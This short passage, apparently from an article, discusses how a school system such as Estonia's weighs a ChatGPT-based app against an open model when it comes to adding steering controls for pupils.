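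A school system or ministry faces the same choice on a larger scale. Estonia's team can rewrite the instructions for its ChatGPT-based app, but it would need OpenAI's help to give pupils steering controls. If it ran an open model, it could add the controls itself but would also have to test them.
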